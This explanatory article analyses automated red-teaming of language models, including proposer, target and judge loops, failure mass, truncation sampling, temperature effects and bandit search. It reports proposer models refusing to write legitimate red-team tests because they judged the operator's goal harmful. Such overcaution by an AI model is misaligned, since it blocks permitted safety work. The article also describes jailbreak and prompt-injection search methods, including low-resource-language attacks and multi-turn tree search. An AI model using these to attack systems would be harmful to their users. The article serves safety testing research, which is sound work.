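# Can model-guided red-teaming find failures that its own model rates as improbable?

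## Red-teaming with a model that proposes the tests

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its faults before somebody else does. When the system is a large language model, or an agent that uses one to read files and operate software, an attack is usually text, such as a question, a request, a document that the agent will come across, or sometimes a whole conversation. Many people still write these tests by hand, but that is slow and expensive, so developers now give much of the work to a second language model. The system under test is the *target*, and the model that writes the tests is the *proposer*, or attacker.

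If the proposer almost never writes the kind of input that triggers a flaw, the search can miss that flaw. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes an early case in which GPT-4 refused a range of harmful requests but engaged with them when they were translated into a language with little training text. A proposer that writes almost entirely in English could have run for weeks without finding that flaw. Testers now know to look for it, and *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) includes robustness across languages among its nine abilities to test. It is harder to find flaws of this type that nobody has yet thought to test for.

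### The loop

Automated red-teaming runs in a loop. The proposer writes a test, the target answers it or acts on it, and a *judge* (a program, another model or a person) decides whether the result counts as a failure. The result then influences the next test. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (Kang, Rawls and colleagues, 2026) splits this feedback step in two. After attempt *x*ₖ fails, a critic writes a diagnosis *c*ₖ, and the proposer P uses both to write the next attempt, *x*ₖ₊₁ = P(*x*ₖ, *c*ₖ).

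*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) is the usual starting point for this line of work. The target was a chatbot that DeepMind had built on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher also generated the test questions, prompted only with the start of a numbered list of questions to ask someone. The researchers used a smaller model, which they had trained to detect offensive replies, to judge the chatbot's answers. The chatbot replied offensively to 18,444 of half a million different questions, or 3.7%.

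That first run used no feedback. Perez and colleagues then tried three ways of using the failures. They put earlier questions into the proposer's prompt as examples, favouring those that had worked; fine-tuned the proposer on the questions that had worked; and trained it by reinforcement learning, with the judge's score as the reward. Reinforcement learning pushed the share of offensive replies above 40%, but 78% of that proposer's questions contained the word "invisible", because it had converged on asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it.

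The first run reached topics that people had missed. Of the 100 noun phrases most likely to mark an offensive reply, 37 never appeared in a comparison set of dialogues produced by paid human adversaries. The humans' questions were themselves offensive 36% of the time, compared with 2.3% for the untrained proposer's. The model and the humans missed different things, which is a reason to use both but not evidence that either finds every failure.

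Today's systems keep the same parts. CART, from Microsoft Research, for example, adds a memory of every verdict and uses it to guide which of 12 risk categories to test in the next round.

### Four ways to search

The simplest search samples tests repeatedly from a fixed model. The proposer's *proposal distribution*, *q*, gives the probability that it will write each possible test, and *q* stays the same whatever the tests find. The half-million-question run used this method.

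A second approach treats testing as a *bandit problem*, a repeated choice among options with unknown average rewards, where only the chosen option's reward is revealed. In CART, the options are risk categories. For each category, the program draws a random number from the distribution Beta(*f* + 1, *n* − *f* + 1), where *n* is the number of tests so far and *f* is the number of failures. It then tests the category with the highest number. This rule, called Thompson sampling, favours categories that have produced failures, but a category with few tests is still chosen sometimes because its distribution is wide. However, the bandit can only choose among the listed categories, and a language model still writes each test.

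Tree search and evolutionary search build new tests from earlier or partial ones. *Value Probes* (Jao and Lampinen, 2026) treats a conversation as a tree in which each branch is a possible next message. The search keeps four conversations open. At each turn, the proposer suggests two next messages for each conversation, the target replies to all eight, and the search keeps the four that look most promising. Twelve turns require 96 replies.

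Qiao, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *EvoFlint*, keep an archive of conversation plans. A language model revises one plan, crosses two, or (in a tenth of cases by default) invents a new one. The score counts both how often a plan works and how severe the target's worst reply was, so a plan that got halfway before a refusal ranks above one that got nowhere. This partial credit can lead the search, in steps, to a test that the proposer would hardly ever write in one go, but it doesn't help if every near miss looks like a flat refusal. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, also evolve their tests, and require the final set to trigger failures in a minimum share of six threat categories. This guards against neglecting a category, but only if someone has already named it.

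The remaining option is to train the proposer by reinforcement learning, which changes *q* itself by making rewarded tests more probable and the rest less probable. Perez and colleagues did this on a small scale, and Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) have since done it in *GPT-Red* with the computing power of a large OpenAI training run.

Working systems mix these, and in nearly all of them a model supplies the candidates. Jao and Lampinen ran one version of their search that picked the surviving conversations at random. They point out that even this version did not sample uniformly from possible conversations, because the proposer had suggested every candidate.

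### What "improbable" can mean

People mean different things when they say that a model rates a failure as improbable, and a remedy for one of these problems may not help with another.

Most directly, the proposer may seldom generate the test, so that *q* is small there. An experiment by Kang and colleagues indicates how much this can matter. They attacked agents in simulated workplaces and used a judge to check whether the harmful action took place. In the two relevant conditions, the target diagnosed why the last attack had failed, and then either a separate session or the target's own session wrote the next attack. Attacks succeeded on 63.2% of tasks when the separate session wrote them and 46.2% when the target's own session did. Part of the drop came from open refusals, which rose from 13.9% to 47.8% of tasks. But GPT-5.1 in one software framework refused only 3.6% of the time, and its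 success rate on direct requests still fell from 85.5% to 60.6%. The target was equally weak in both conditions but looked more robust when the proposer wrote worse tests, so a reported robustness figure depends partly on the proposer.

In other cases the proposer could write the test, but the *search policy* gives that step little weight. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) studies prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material an agent will read. Its program works through 132 ways of building such an instruction, starting with those the researchers judged most likely to work. Disguised text comes near the end of the list, and by default the program stops at the first success. On an easily broken task, it therefore never tries the disguised versions, although the proposer would have written them if asked. In tree search, a learned policy can decide what to try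 first. The policy and the proposer may even be the same model. Jao and Lampinen suggest, for future work, using the proposer's probabilities as the prior that guides a deeper tree search.

A *value model* predicts how well a candidate will do, and a low prediction can keep the candidate from running. In each round, Zymet and colleagues assemble 500 random candidate instructions, score them with a small neural network, and run only the top one. The scores contain some deliberate randomness, so a candidate with a low prediction can still be run, but the 499 candidates not run in a round produce no evidence that could correct the network.

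In the conversation search of Jao and Lampinen, the value model reads the target's internal activations and predicts later judge scores. Against Gemma 3 27B, on a scale from 0 to 1, the mean peak score was 0.72 with random selection and about 0.80 with the value model, while a standard audit with the same token budget reached 0.57. But the search can miss failures that develop slowly, because if it drops a conversation, it never reaches a failure that would have appeared six turns later. The value model also learned from branches that earlier audits had explored, so types of conversation those audits never tried did not inform its predictions.

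"Improbable" may also mean that real users seldom send such an input. The distribution of real inputs can differ from *q* in both directions. For example, a request in a small language is improbable under *q* but ordinary for the people who speak it. Perez and colleagues warned that a failure that shows up in only a few generated tests may be more common in deployment, so testers should examine small groups of failures as well as large ones. Search results also should not be read as rates of harm. Zhang and colleagues say that their figures describe what the search discovers, since it deliberately concentrates on weak spots. An attacker is not limited to what ordinary users send, and can send a rare input repeatedly once it works.

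Red-teaming can also miss a failure for a reason unrelated to probability, which is that the judge does not recognise it. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight automatic judges on 1,040 replies from two older Llama models, 48 of which human labellers had marked as successful attacks. The classifier that comes with HarmBench, a widely used benchmark, missed 21 of the 48, and OpenAI's moderation tool missed 35. Llama Guard 3 missed only 3, but it also flagged 20 replies that the humans had not. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that model judges did only slightly better than chance on average across 6,442 human-verified samples. Judges vary widely, though, and the best one in the Llama comparison agreed with the humans fairly closely (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Programs that check for a concrete event, such as whether the agent sent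 an email, avoid much of this problem.

If a judge catches a fixed share of the failures in some class, the misses only slow the search. If it misses the whole class, no amount of exploration helps, and feedback can make the problem worse. CART's bandit counts an unrecognised failure as a pass, so it then tests that category less often when it should test it more. The remedy is a better judge or a person who reads the stored transcripts.

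### One prompt and its class

The probability that the proposer assigns to a single prompt is also a misleading measure of how surprising the prompt is. A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. If every token in a 100-token test had probability 0.5, the whole test would have probability 0.5¹⁰⁰, or about 8 in 10³¹, even though nothing in it was surprising. Any particular text of that length is extremely improbable, however ordinary it is.

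What matters is how often the proposer writes *some* test that exposes the flaw. A *failure class* F is a set of tests that make the target fail in the same way, and its *failure mass* is the sum of their probabilities:

m(F) = Σ q(x), over all tests x in F.

A proposer that chooses between two equally likely tokens at each of 100 positions can write about 1.3 × 10³⁰ different tests, each with a probability of about 8 in 10³¹. If the target fails whenever the first token is a certain one, the failing tests have a total probability, or failure mass, of 1/2. If the failure requires particular tokens at ten positions, the mass is 1 in 1,024, and at thirty positions it is about 1 in a billion. Any single test has the same probability in all three cases, so that probability can't be used to infer the failure mass.

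The sum depends on how tests are grouped, and there is no agreed way to group them. Damianakis and Psounis use a taxonomy of six broad classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques, and count successes by technique, regardless of wording. Finer groups have smaller masses. Some grouping is still necessary, because the *attack success rate*, the share of tests or scenarios in which the attacker causes a failure, can rise while the search finds fewer kinds of failure. Damianakis and Psounis cite a comparison from a system called ASPIRE. A search that only exploited known weaknesses succeeded 45.5% of the time and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while one that only explored succeeded 40.0% of the time and found 81.

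Failure mass also depends on how the tester runs the proposer, including its prompt, sampling settings and filters. Perez and colleagues sampled each token only from the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability, and they discarded any text without a question mark. A flaw that only a statement could trigger therefore had a failure mass of zero in their main run. It lay outside the *support* of *q*, the set of tests with any probability, so generating more questions would not have found it. A new prompt can move a great deal of mass at once. When the researchers asked for questions about phone numbers, 100,000 tests produced 3,206 replies containing a phone number, but someone first had to think of asking about phone numbers.

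With the prompt and settings fixed, the mass of a class determines how many tests from that class a run is likely to contain. Half a million draws from the two-token proposer would contain about 490 tests from the class with mass 1 in 1,024, and almost certainly none from the class with mass 1 in a billion.

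## How often a fixed proposer reaches an unlikely failure

Suppose a proposer draws every test independently from the same distribution *q*, and a failure class has mass *m*. One test misses the class with probability 1 − *m*, so all *n* tests miss it with probability (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

P(hit) = 1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ,

which is close to 1 − e^(−*mn*) when *m* is small. The average wait for the first hit is 1/*m* tests.

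If a failure class has a probability mass *m* of one in a million, a run of 100,000 tests has about a 9.5% chance of finding it. The first hit takes a million tests on average, but a run of that length still misses the class 37% of the time. For a 95% chance of at least one hit, the number of tests *n* must satisfy (1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *m*), or about 3 million.

| Failure mass | Chance of a hit in 10,000 tests | In 100,000 | In 1 million | Tests for a 95% chance |
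|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% | 300,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 3 billion |

Many evaluations are far smaller than this. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the same arithmetic to published sets of test prompts. AdvBench, a widely used set, has 520 prompts. If a target fails on one prompt in a thousand, a set of that size shows no failures 59% of the time. Perez and colleagues generated hundreds of thousands of questions partly for this reason. They expected their proposer to neglect some topics, and generating more questions made it more likely that each topic would come up at least a few times.

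A run can find many rare failures and still miss most of them. If a target had 1,000 separate failure classes, and each test had a one-in-a-million chance of hitting any given class, 100,000 tests would find about 95 of the classes and miss the other 905.

The formula also assumes that every test in the class makes the target fail and that the judge detects every failure. Targets usually generate their replies at random too, so a target may fail a test on one try and pass it on the next. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) gives one in a million as an example of how rarely a well-trained model might answer a given prompt unsafely. A tester who samples ten replies per prompt will almost never see a failure that rare. Multiplying *m* by the chance that the target fails on a test from the class, and by the chance that the judge catches the failure,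 accounts for this. For example, a class with a mass of one in 100,000 that fails on one try in five, with a judge that catches half the failures, is as hard to find as a class with a mass of one in a million that always fails and is always caught.

Draws with fresh random seeds are independent even if the proposer keeps repeating itself, because its habits are already part of *q*. But tests that share a starting point, such as 25 tests written in a single reply, are not independent and tend to succeed or fail together. Kaur uses a standard, approximate correction for this, dividing the number of tests by 1 + (*s* − 1)ρ, where *s* is the number of tests in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 100,000 tests are equivalent to about 29,000 independent ones. When an attacker adapts each message to the last reply, Kaur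 counts the whole campaign as one trial, however many messages it contains.

### Where exact zeros come from

A bigger budget helps if a class has a small mass, but not if its mass is zero, because the chance of missing it, (1 − *m*)ⁿ, is then 1 for every *n*. A language model on its own gives every text up to the maximum length some probability, though it may be far too small to matter, because the function that turns its scores into probabilities always gives a positive number. The exact zeros come from the way testers run the model.

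One source is the sampling method. The usual ways of generating text drop unlikely tokens on purpose. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, write the general rule in this form: at each position there is an allowed set A, and

P′(token) = P(token) / Z if the token is in A, and 0 otherwise,

where Z is the total probability of the tokens in A. Top-*k* sampling puts the *k* most likely tokens in A. Top-*p* sampling uses the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. Say the candidates at some position have probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.12, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01. With *p* = 0.9, the first three stay, since they add up to 0.92, and the other three drop to zero. A flaw that depends on the fifth token would have taken 50 draws on average to reach at that position. After truncation it is out of reach.

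In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) measured how much ordinary human writing such rules exclude. They ran fiction, news and Wikipedia articles through five open models and checked whether each human-written token was in the allowed set. Top-*k* excluded 18% of the human tokens at *k* = 10 and 8% at *k* = 50. Top-*p* excluded 8% at *p* = 0.9 and 3.9% at *p* = 0.95, the setting that Perez and colleagues used for their proposer. Garcés Arias and colleagues also warn that a text-generation library's default settings can exclude more tokens than the user's chosen value would alone.

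If each token in a 100-token human text independently had a 3.9% chance of being excluded, only about 2% of such texts could be generated word for word. Garcés Arias and colleagues point out that exclusions need not be independent. Even if one wording is excluded, another may trigger the same failure. A class of tests becomes unreachable only if every test in it contains an excluded token, but exclusions at a single position can be enough. For example, if no word of some language is ever allowed at the start of a test, every test that begins in that language has probability zero.

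Fixed templates and catalogues restrict the tests more visibly. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a system that broke a taxonomy of risks into small entries, inserted them into prompt templates, and had GPT-3.5 write roughly 128,000 questions from the resulting prompts. The system adjusted its sampling to spread the questions evenly over the entries, but a risk missing from the taxonomy could come up only by accident.

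*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an agent from the security firm Dreadnode that chooses attacks from a catalogue after an operator describes a goal in plain language. The catalogue holds more than 45 types of attack and more than 450 ways of transforming a prompt, such as translating it. In a trial against Llama Scout, an open model from Meta, the agent made 7,727 attempts using three types of attack and four transformations, plus untransformed text. Ten times as many attempts with the same settings would not have tried any of the other transformations in the catalogue. Dheekonda and colleagues also write that no fixed catalogue "can claim complete coverage".

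Filters on finished tests work like truncation, but on whole texts. If a filter accepts a set V of tests, the mass of a failure class F becomes

m′(F) = q(F ∩ V) / q(V).

Filtering gives tests outside V zero probability and makes the rest more probable. A filter that discards 80% of the proposer's output makes any class it leaves intact five times as probable, so filtering often helps. The risk is that it also discards tests a real attacker would send. In GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues reject attacks that break the expected format of a tool's output, and attempts to obtain harmful answers that don't resemble a plausible user's conversation. They also let the attacker alter only a single tool response or a set of unprivileged files. These rules keep the attacks realistic, but they prevent the search from finding a flaw that appears only when an attacker plants text in two separate web pages.

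### Proposers that refuse

A proposer may also refuse to write the test. Dheekonda and colleagues list Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as the model that wrote the attacks and judged the results, but their paper doesn't discuss refusals. In an interview for Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, Dheekonda described seeing the agent refuse to assemble legitimate tests because its underlying model classified the operator's goal as harmful. According to the article, which gives the model's name as Kimi 2.5, the team chose Kimi because models with strong safety training decline to prepare attacks on subjects such as self-harm or chemical and biological weapons. Dheekonda's account comes from practice and includes no refusal rate. *ATTCK-R* (2026) also reports that most of the instruction-tuned models considered as attackers refused to write adversarial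 prompts, even when told that the purpose was red-teaming.

How much refusals harm a search depends on how they are distributed. Suppose a proposer refuses half of all requests. If it refuses at random, every class keeps half its mass and the wait doubles. If it always refuses the same half, the classes in that half have zero mass and the others are unaffected. The average refusal rate is 50% in both cases, so testers need refusal rates for each subject. The second pattern is more worrying because a model trained to avoid dangerous subjects will refuse most on the subjects where a failure would do the most damage.

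In some experiments, Wallace and colleagues used an internal "helpful-only" model, one without the usual training to refuse. Testers without such a model can look for a more compliant one, as Dreadnode did, or mix in a second proposer that refuses different things.

### Why a higher temperature is not enough

The obvious way to get more unusual tests from a fixed model is to raise its sampling temperature, *T*. This setting changes the probability *p*ᵢ of each possible next token to

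*p*ᵢ(*T*) = *p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ^(1/*T*).

A temperature of *T* = 1 leaves the distribution unchanged. Lower values favour the likely tokens more, and higher values flatten the distribution. Temperature never turns a positive probability into zero. It can't undo top-*k* truncation, because it doesn't change the tokens' ranking and the same *k* survive. Raising it can undo some top-*p* truncation if the software applies temperature first, because a flatter distribution needs more tokens to reach a total of *p*.

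But nonsense also becomes more likely. In an invented example, a proposer chooses a token at each of ten positions. At each position, one token has probability 0.9, ten sensible alternatives have probability 0.009 each, and 10,000 nonsensical tokens have probability one in a million each. The target fails if three particular alternatives appear at three set positions and the other seven positions contain no nonsense.

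| Temperature | Chance of nonsense at each position | Failure mass | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1% | 6.8 in 10 million | 1.5 million tests |
| 1.2 | 8% | 24 in 10 million | 420,000 tests |
| 1.5 | 42% | 1.3 in 10 million | 7.7 million tests |

A small increase shortens the wait to less than a third of what it was at the start. A larger increase makes it five times as long as at the start. Each of the three required tokens has become about twice as likely, but almost every test now has nonsense in at least one of the other seven positions.

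*Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang et al., 2026) studied this problem in 14 language models. The models put most of their probability on a few answers. GPT-5.5, for instance, repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city. The less likely tokens formed a long tail that mixed valid and invalid ones, and raising the temperature moved much of the probability to the invalid ones. Cutting off enough of the tail to remove the invalid tokens also removed valid ones.

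They also proved that the problem would remain even if every valid token ranked above every invalid one. Their theorem assumes that token probabilities fall geometrically with rank and that nearly all of the model's texts are valid. If each valid text offers a real choice at *b* positions, the effective number of different valid texts is at most about 2^(−*b*) times the total number of valid texts. With ten such positions, the fraction is roughly one in a thousand.

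Experiments with other kinds of output fit this account. In *How Creative Are Large Language Models in Generating Molecules?* (2026), the molecules that Llama 3 8B proposed stayed valid up to a temperature of about 1.0. At 1.25 and 1.5, validity fell noticeably while diversity kept rising. Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues found in *Top-H Decoding* (2025) that stories written with top-*p* sampling often became fragmented and incoherent at high temperatures. The best temperature for a red-teaming proposer may well be different, and it depends on the flaw. Perez and colleagues note that earlier searches often found unintelligible strings that made models fail, and a high temperature might reach such failures sooner.

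According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, Claude 5 Sonnet ignores the settings for temperature, top-*p* and top-*k*. A tester who uses it as a proposer can therefore change the prompt but not the sampling.

### What a run without failures rules out

If *n* independent tests produce no failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure mass *m* is about 3/*n*. This *rule of three* comes from setting the probability of no failures, (1 − *m*)ⁿ, to 0.05 and solving for *m*. After 100,000 tests without a failure, the bound is about 3 in 100,000. If the true mass were larger, fewer than 5% of runs of that length would produce no failures.

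The lower end of the range is zero, so a run with no failures doesn't show whether the target has no flaw or a rare one. Such runs also can't be used to rank two good targets. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes this problem for models before and after fine-tuning. Two thousand samples from each typically contain no failures, so they don't show whether fine-tuning made failures rarer.

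The bound also applies only to the proposer's own distribution. Perez and colleagues were careful about this in 2022, when they wrote that a run without failures is evidence of low risk "on the distribution of tested cases". Real users' requests can be distributed very differently. Imagine a target that handles every request in English correctly and fails on every request in a certain small language:

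| | Requests in English | Requests in the small language |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the proposer's tests | 999,999 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Share of real users' requests | 98% | 2% |
| Share on which the target fails | 0% | 100% |

A run of 100,000 tests finds no failures about 90% of the time, and the rule of three then gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 3 in 100,000. That bound is correct for the proposer's inputs, which fail one time in a million, but the target fails on 2% of real requests, more than 600 times the bound. If users sent half their requests in the small language, the failure rate would be 50% and the test results would look the same.

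To apply the bound to users, the tester needs an assumption that links the two distributions, such as that no test is more than *c* times as likely to come from users as from the proposer. The failure rate among users is then at most *c* times the failure mass, so after a clean run the bound becomes 3*c*/*n*. In the example, *c* would have to be at least 20,000, which raises the bound from 3 in 100,000 to at least 60%, valid but too high to be useful. If the proposer never wrote in the small language, no value of *c* would satisfy the assumption.

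Kaur found signs of such a gap in practice. Prompts within AdvBench and HarmBench were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to 9,089 real user queries. Both are fixed sets of hostile prompts, so they are meant to differ somewhat from everyday use, and the comparison doesn't measure how closely they resemble what real attackers send.

A clean run is also weak evidence that a particular flaw doesn't exist. Suppose a tester starts out believing there is a 50% chance that the target has a flaw that each test has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering. After 100,000 clean tests, that probability falls only to 47.5%, and reducing it to 5% takes about 3 million. If the proposer can never write an input that triggers the flaw, the probability stays at 50% however many tests are run. Forecasts based on extreme-value statistics and estimates of the unseen mass can provide more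 information from the same tests, but they also depend on what the proposer can write.

How strongly a clean run suggests that a model lacks a flaw depends on how often the same procedure finds that flaw in a model known to have it. Kaur therefore recommends measuring this detection rate on a reference model with the flaw. Laboratories often build such models, Kaur writes, but almost none publish the rate.

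## Exploration guarantees in bandit problems

If a proposer samples from a fixed distribution, its results don't affect later tests, so its millionth test is no more likely to find a failure than its first. Feedback can greatly shorten the search if some of it arrives before the first complete failure.

Suppose a failure depends on five choices in how a test is written, and the proposer makes each of them correctly with probability 0.05. Blind sampling has to get all five right in the same test, which happens with probability 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million, and takes 3.2 million tests on average. If the judge's score rises with each correct choice, and the search can keep that choice while it varies the others, each choice takes 20 tests on average and all five take 100. In general, this feedback reduces the average number of tests from 1/(*p*₁ × … × *p*₅) to 1/*p*₁ + … + 1/*p*₅, where each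 *p* is the probability of making one of the choices correctly.

Other scores rise only when several choices are right together, which puts the wait somewhere in between:

| When the score rises | Average number of tests |
|---|---|
| After each correct choice | 100 |
| After two, after four, and after all five | 400 + 400 + 20 = 820 |
| After three, after four, and after all five | 8,000 + 20 + 20 = 8,040 |
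| Only after all five | 3.2 million |

In the last row, feedback loses its advantage because every unsuccessful test returns the same zero. An adaptive search can do little more than avoid repeating itself. If each choice has 20 equally likely options, there are 3.2 million combinations, and avoiding repeats only halves the average number of tests, from 3.2 million for a blind search to 1.6 million.

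### Why UCB1 tries everything on its list

Bandit theory asks how well a search can do when it has to learn from such feedback which of several options pays best. Its usual yardstick is *regret*, the reward that the search loses by not choosing the best option every time. Over *T* tests,

regret = *T* × μ* − (expected total reward),

where μ* is the average reward of the best option. If every successful attack earns a reward of 1, and the best attack style works 60% of the time, then 1,000 tests could yield about 600 successes. A search that gets 450 has a regret of 150.

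The best-known rule with a guarantee is UCB1, from Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*. It tries each option once. After that, at test *t*, it chooses the option with the highest value of

(average reward so far) + √(2 ln *t* / *n*ᵢ),

where *n*ᵢ is the number of times it has already tried option *i*. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks each time the search tries the option and grows slowly while the search neglects it, so no option on the list can stay neglected for ever. (PUCT, the rule in AlphaZero-style tree search, multiplies its bonus by a learned probability, which changes this.)

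If one attack style has an average reward of 0.6 and another has failed in all 50 of its tests, then at test 19,000 the successful style scores 0.632 and the failing one scores 0.628, all of it bonus. Around test 21,000 the failing style's score becomes the higher of the two, and the algorithm tests it a 51st time.

Auer and colleagues proved that UCB1 chooses a worse option *i* at most

8 ln *n* / Δᵢ² + 1 + π²/3

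times on average in *n* tests, where Δᵢ is the gap between its average reward and the best one. The rewards must lie between 0 and 1 but can otherwise have any distribution. UCB1 can prefer a worse option for only three reasons: the best option has had bad luck, the worse option has had good luck, or the worse option's bonus is still more than half the gap. For given numbers of tests, either kind of luck has a probability of at most *t*⁻⁴ at test *t*, which adds up to a small constant over the whole run. The bonus falls below half the gap once the option has had 8 ln *n* / Δᵢ² tests. Summing Δᵢ times the bound over all the worse options gives a regret that grows only with the logarithm of *n*, and an older theorem by Lai and Robbins, which Auer and colleagues cite, shows that no rule can improve on logarithmic growth.

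The bound is less useful at the budgets of many red-teaming runs. With 10,000 tests and a gap of 0.3, it allows about 820 tests of the worse option. With a gap of 0.05, it allows more than 29,000, which exceeds the total budget. At that gap, the bound has no effect until a run passes about 33,000 tests.

Regret is also an awkward goal for a red team because it counts successes whether or not they are new. Suppose the failing style above works one time in a thousand. The 50 tests that UCB1 gave it had a 5% chance of revealing that. Splitting the 21,000 tests evenly between the two styles would almost certainly have revealed it, but would have produced thousands fewer successes of the kind the tester already knew about. UCB1 guarantees tests for every listed option, but a logarithmic number may be far too few to expose a rare failure.

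Red-teamers use these rules. *RedTWIZ* (2025), a system built for a competition, treats each attack strategy as an option. In its comparison of selection rules, each rule chose strategies for 200 attempts, after 200 initial attempts that cycled evenly through them. Ziakas, Loo and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Bandit*, trained ten small add-ons to an attacker model, each for one style of attack such as slang, role play or misspellings, and used a bandit algorithm to choose among them. Against GPT-4o, a UCB rule succeeded on the first attempt for 29.8% of harmful requests, compared with 36.6% for a greedier rule that picked a random style a tenth of the time. Within ten attempts, UCB succeeded for 93.3% and the greedier rule for 85.6%, as one would expect if UCB used its early attempts to learn. On GPT-4o-mini, however, the greedier rule was still ahead at ten attempts. Ziakas and colleagues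 counted a reply as a success if it contained no refusal words from a list, which is a crude test.

The ten styles do not include translation into another language, so this system would not have found GPT-4's weakness in languages with little training text, despite UCB's guarantee. Adding a style requires training only one more add-on.

### What a poor prior costs in Thompson sampling

Unlike UCB1, Thompson sampling can start with assumptions about which options are good. It keeps a probability for each candidate model of how the rewards work, draws one model at random according to those probabilities, chooses the option that would be best if that model were true, and updates the probabilities with the result. CART's bandit is a simple case in which every risk category starts out the same. A tester could instead base the starting probabilities on a language model's judgement of which attacks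 are likely to work, and would then want to know how much worse the method would perform if that judgement were wrong.

Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, answered this for the smallest interesting case, with two actions and two models. In red-teaming terms, the actions could be a usual and an unusual style of attack. The usual style succeeds half the time under both models. The unusual style succeeds with probability 1/2 + Δ under the true model and 1/2 − Δ under the false one. The search gives the true model a prior probability of *p*. They proved that in the worst case, regret grows as

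√(*T*/*p*).

The upper bound requires that no single result can change the relative likelihood of the two models by more than a fixed factor. The matching lower bound doesn't require this, and it holds when *p* is at most 1/2 and *T* is at least 1/*p*.

The growth rate comes from a shortage of informative tests. The usual style succeeds equally often under both models, so only tests of the unusual style can show which model is true. Thompson sampling chooses the unusual style with probability equal to its current belief in the true model, which starts at *p*. While that belief stays low, only about *pT* of *T* tests are informative, and each provides information proportional to Δ². Liu and Li set Δ = 1/√(8*pT*), which keeps the total information too small to identify the true model. The search therefore keeps choosing the usual style and loses Δ nearly every time, or about Δ*T* = √(*T*/(8*p*))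 in total.

With *T* = 10,000 and *p* = 1/100, for example, Δ is about 0.035, so the unusual style succeeds 53.5% of the time. A search that never tried it would lose about 354 successes. The theorem guarantees a loss of only about 4, because its constant, 1/(168√2), is very small. The constant in the upper bound is very large. The theorem therefore shows how worst-case regret grows as *p* shrinks (a prior 100 times smaller makes it ten times larger) but doesn't predict the regret of a particular run.

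The condition *T* ≥ 1/*p* rules out runs too short for the formula to make sense. With rewards between 0 and 1, regret can't exceed *T*, but √(*T*/*p*) would exceed *T* in any run shorter than 1/*p*. In such a run, the search would also try the unusual style less than once on average.

The square root in the regret bound can't be compared directly with the 1/*m* wait of blind sampling, because regret and waiting time are different quantities. To bring the average loss per test down to ε, *T* has to reach about 1/(*p*ε²), ignoring constants. For a prior of one in a million and a loss of 0.1 per test, that is 100 million tests. The required number of tests still grows in proportion to 1/*p*, as it did for the fixed proposer.

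A good prior also reduces regret. Liu and Li show that when *p*, the prior probability of the true model, is close to 1, worst-case regret grows as √((1 − *p*)*T*). Over 10,000 tests, regret is then about 10 for a prior of 0.99, compared with 1,000 for a prior of 0.01, up to constants. They also prove that the inverse of the true model's probability stays constant on average, however the search chooses its tests, so the chance of that probability ever falling to a tenth of its starting value is at most 10%. A few misleading results therefore seldom eliminate the true model. If it starts out improbable, it stays that way because the search hardly ever runs the tests that would support it.

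A prior of exactly zero is another matter. Bayes' rule gives the updated probability of a model θ as

new *p*(θ) = *p*(θ) × L(θ) / Σ *p*(η) × L(η),

where L(θ) is the likelihood of the observed result under θ, and the sum runs over all the models η. A probability of one in a million can grow to near certainty if the results keep favouring the model. Zero times any likelihood is zero, so no result can revive a model that the prior excluded.

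Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, worked out what Thompson sampling does when the truth is not among its models at all. For two options, two models and normally distributed rewards, they found that the outcome depends on which model the evidence from each option favours. An invented example shows the most treacherous case, with average scores from a judge:

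| | Attack style A | Attack style B |
|---|---|---|
| True average score | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Prediction of model 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Prediction of model 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Model 1 recommends style A, and tests of style A support model 1 because they score about 0.5, as it predicted. Tests of style B support model 2 in the same way, so an early lead for either model can reinforce itself. If model 1 leads, the search almost stops testing style B and loses 0.3 per test for as long as it runs, although nothing in its results looks wrong. If testing the style each model recommends instead produced evidence against that model, the search would keep switching between styles. Dai and colleagues show that regret grows in proportion to *T* in both situations, so a longer run doesn't reduce the average loss.

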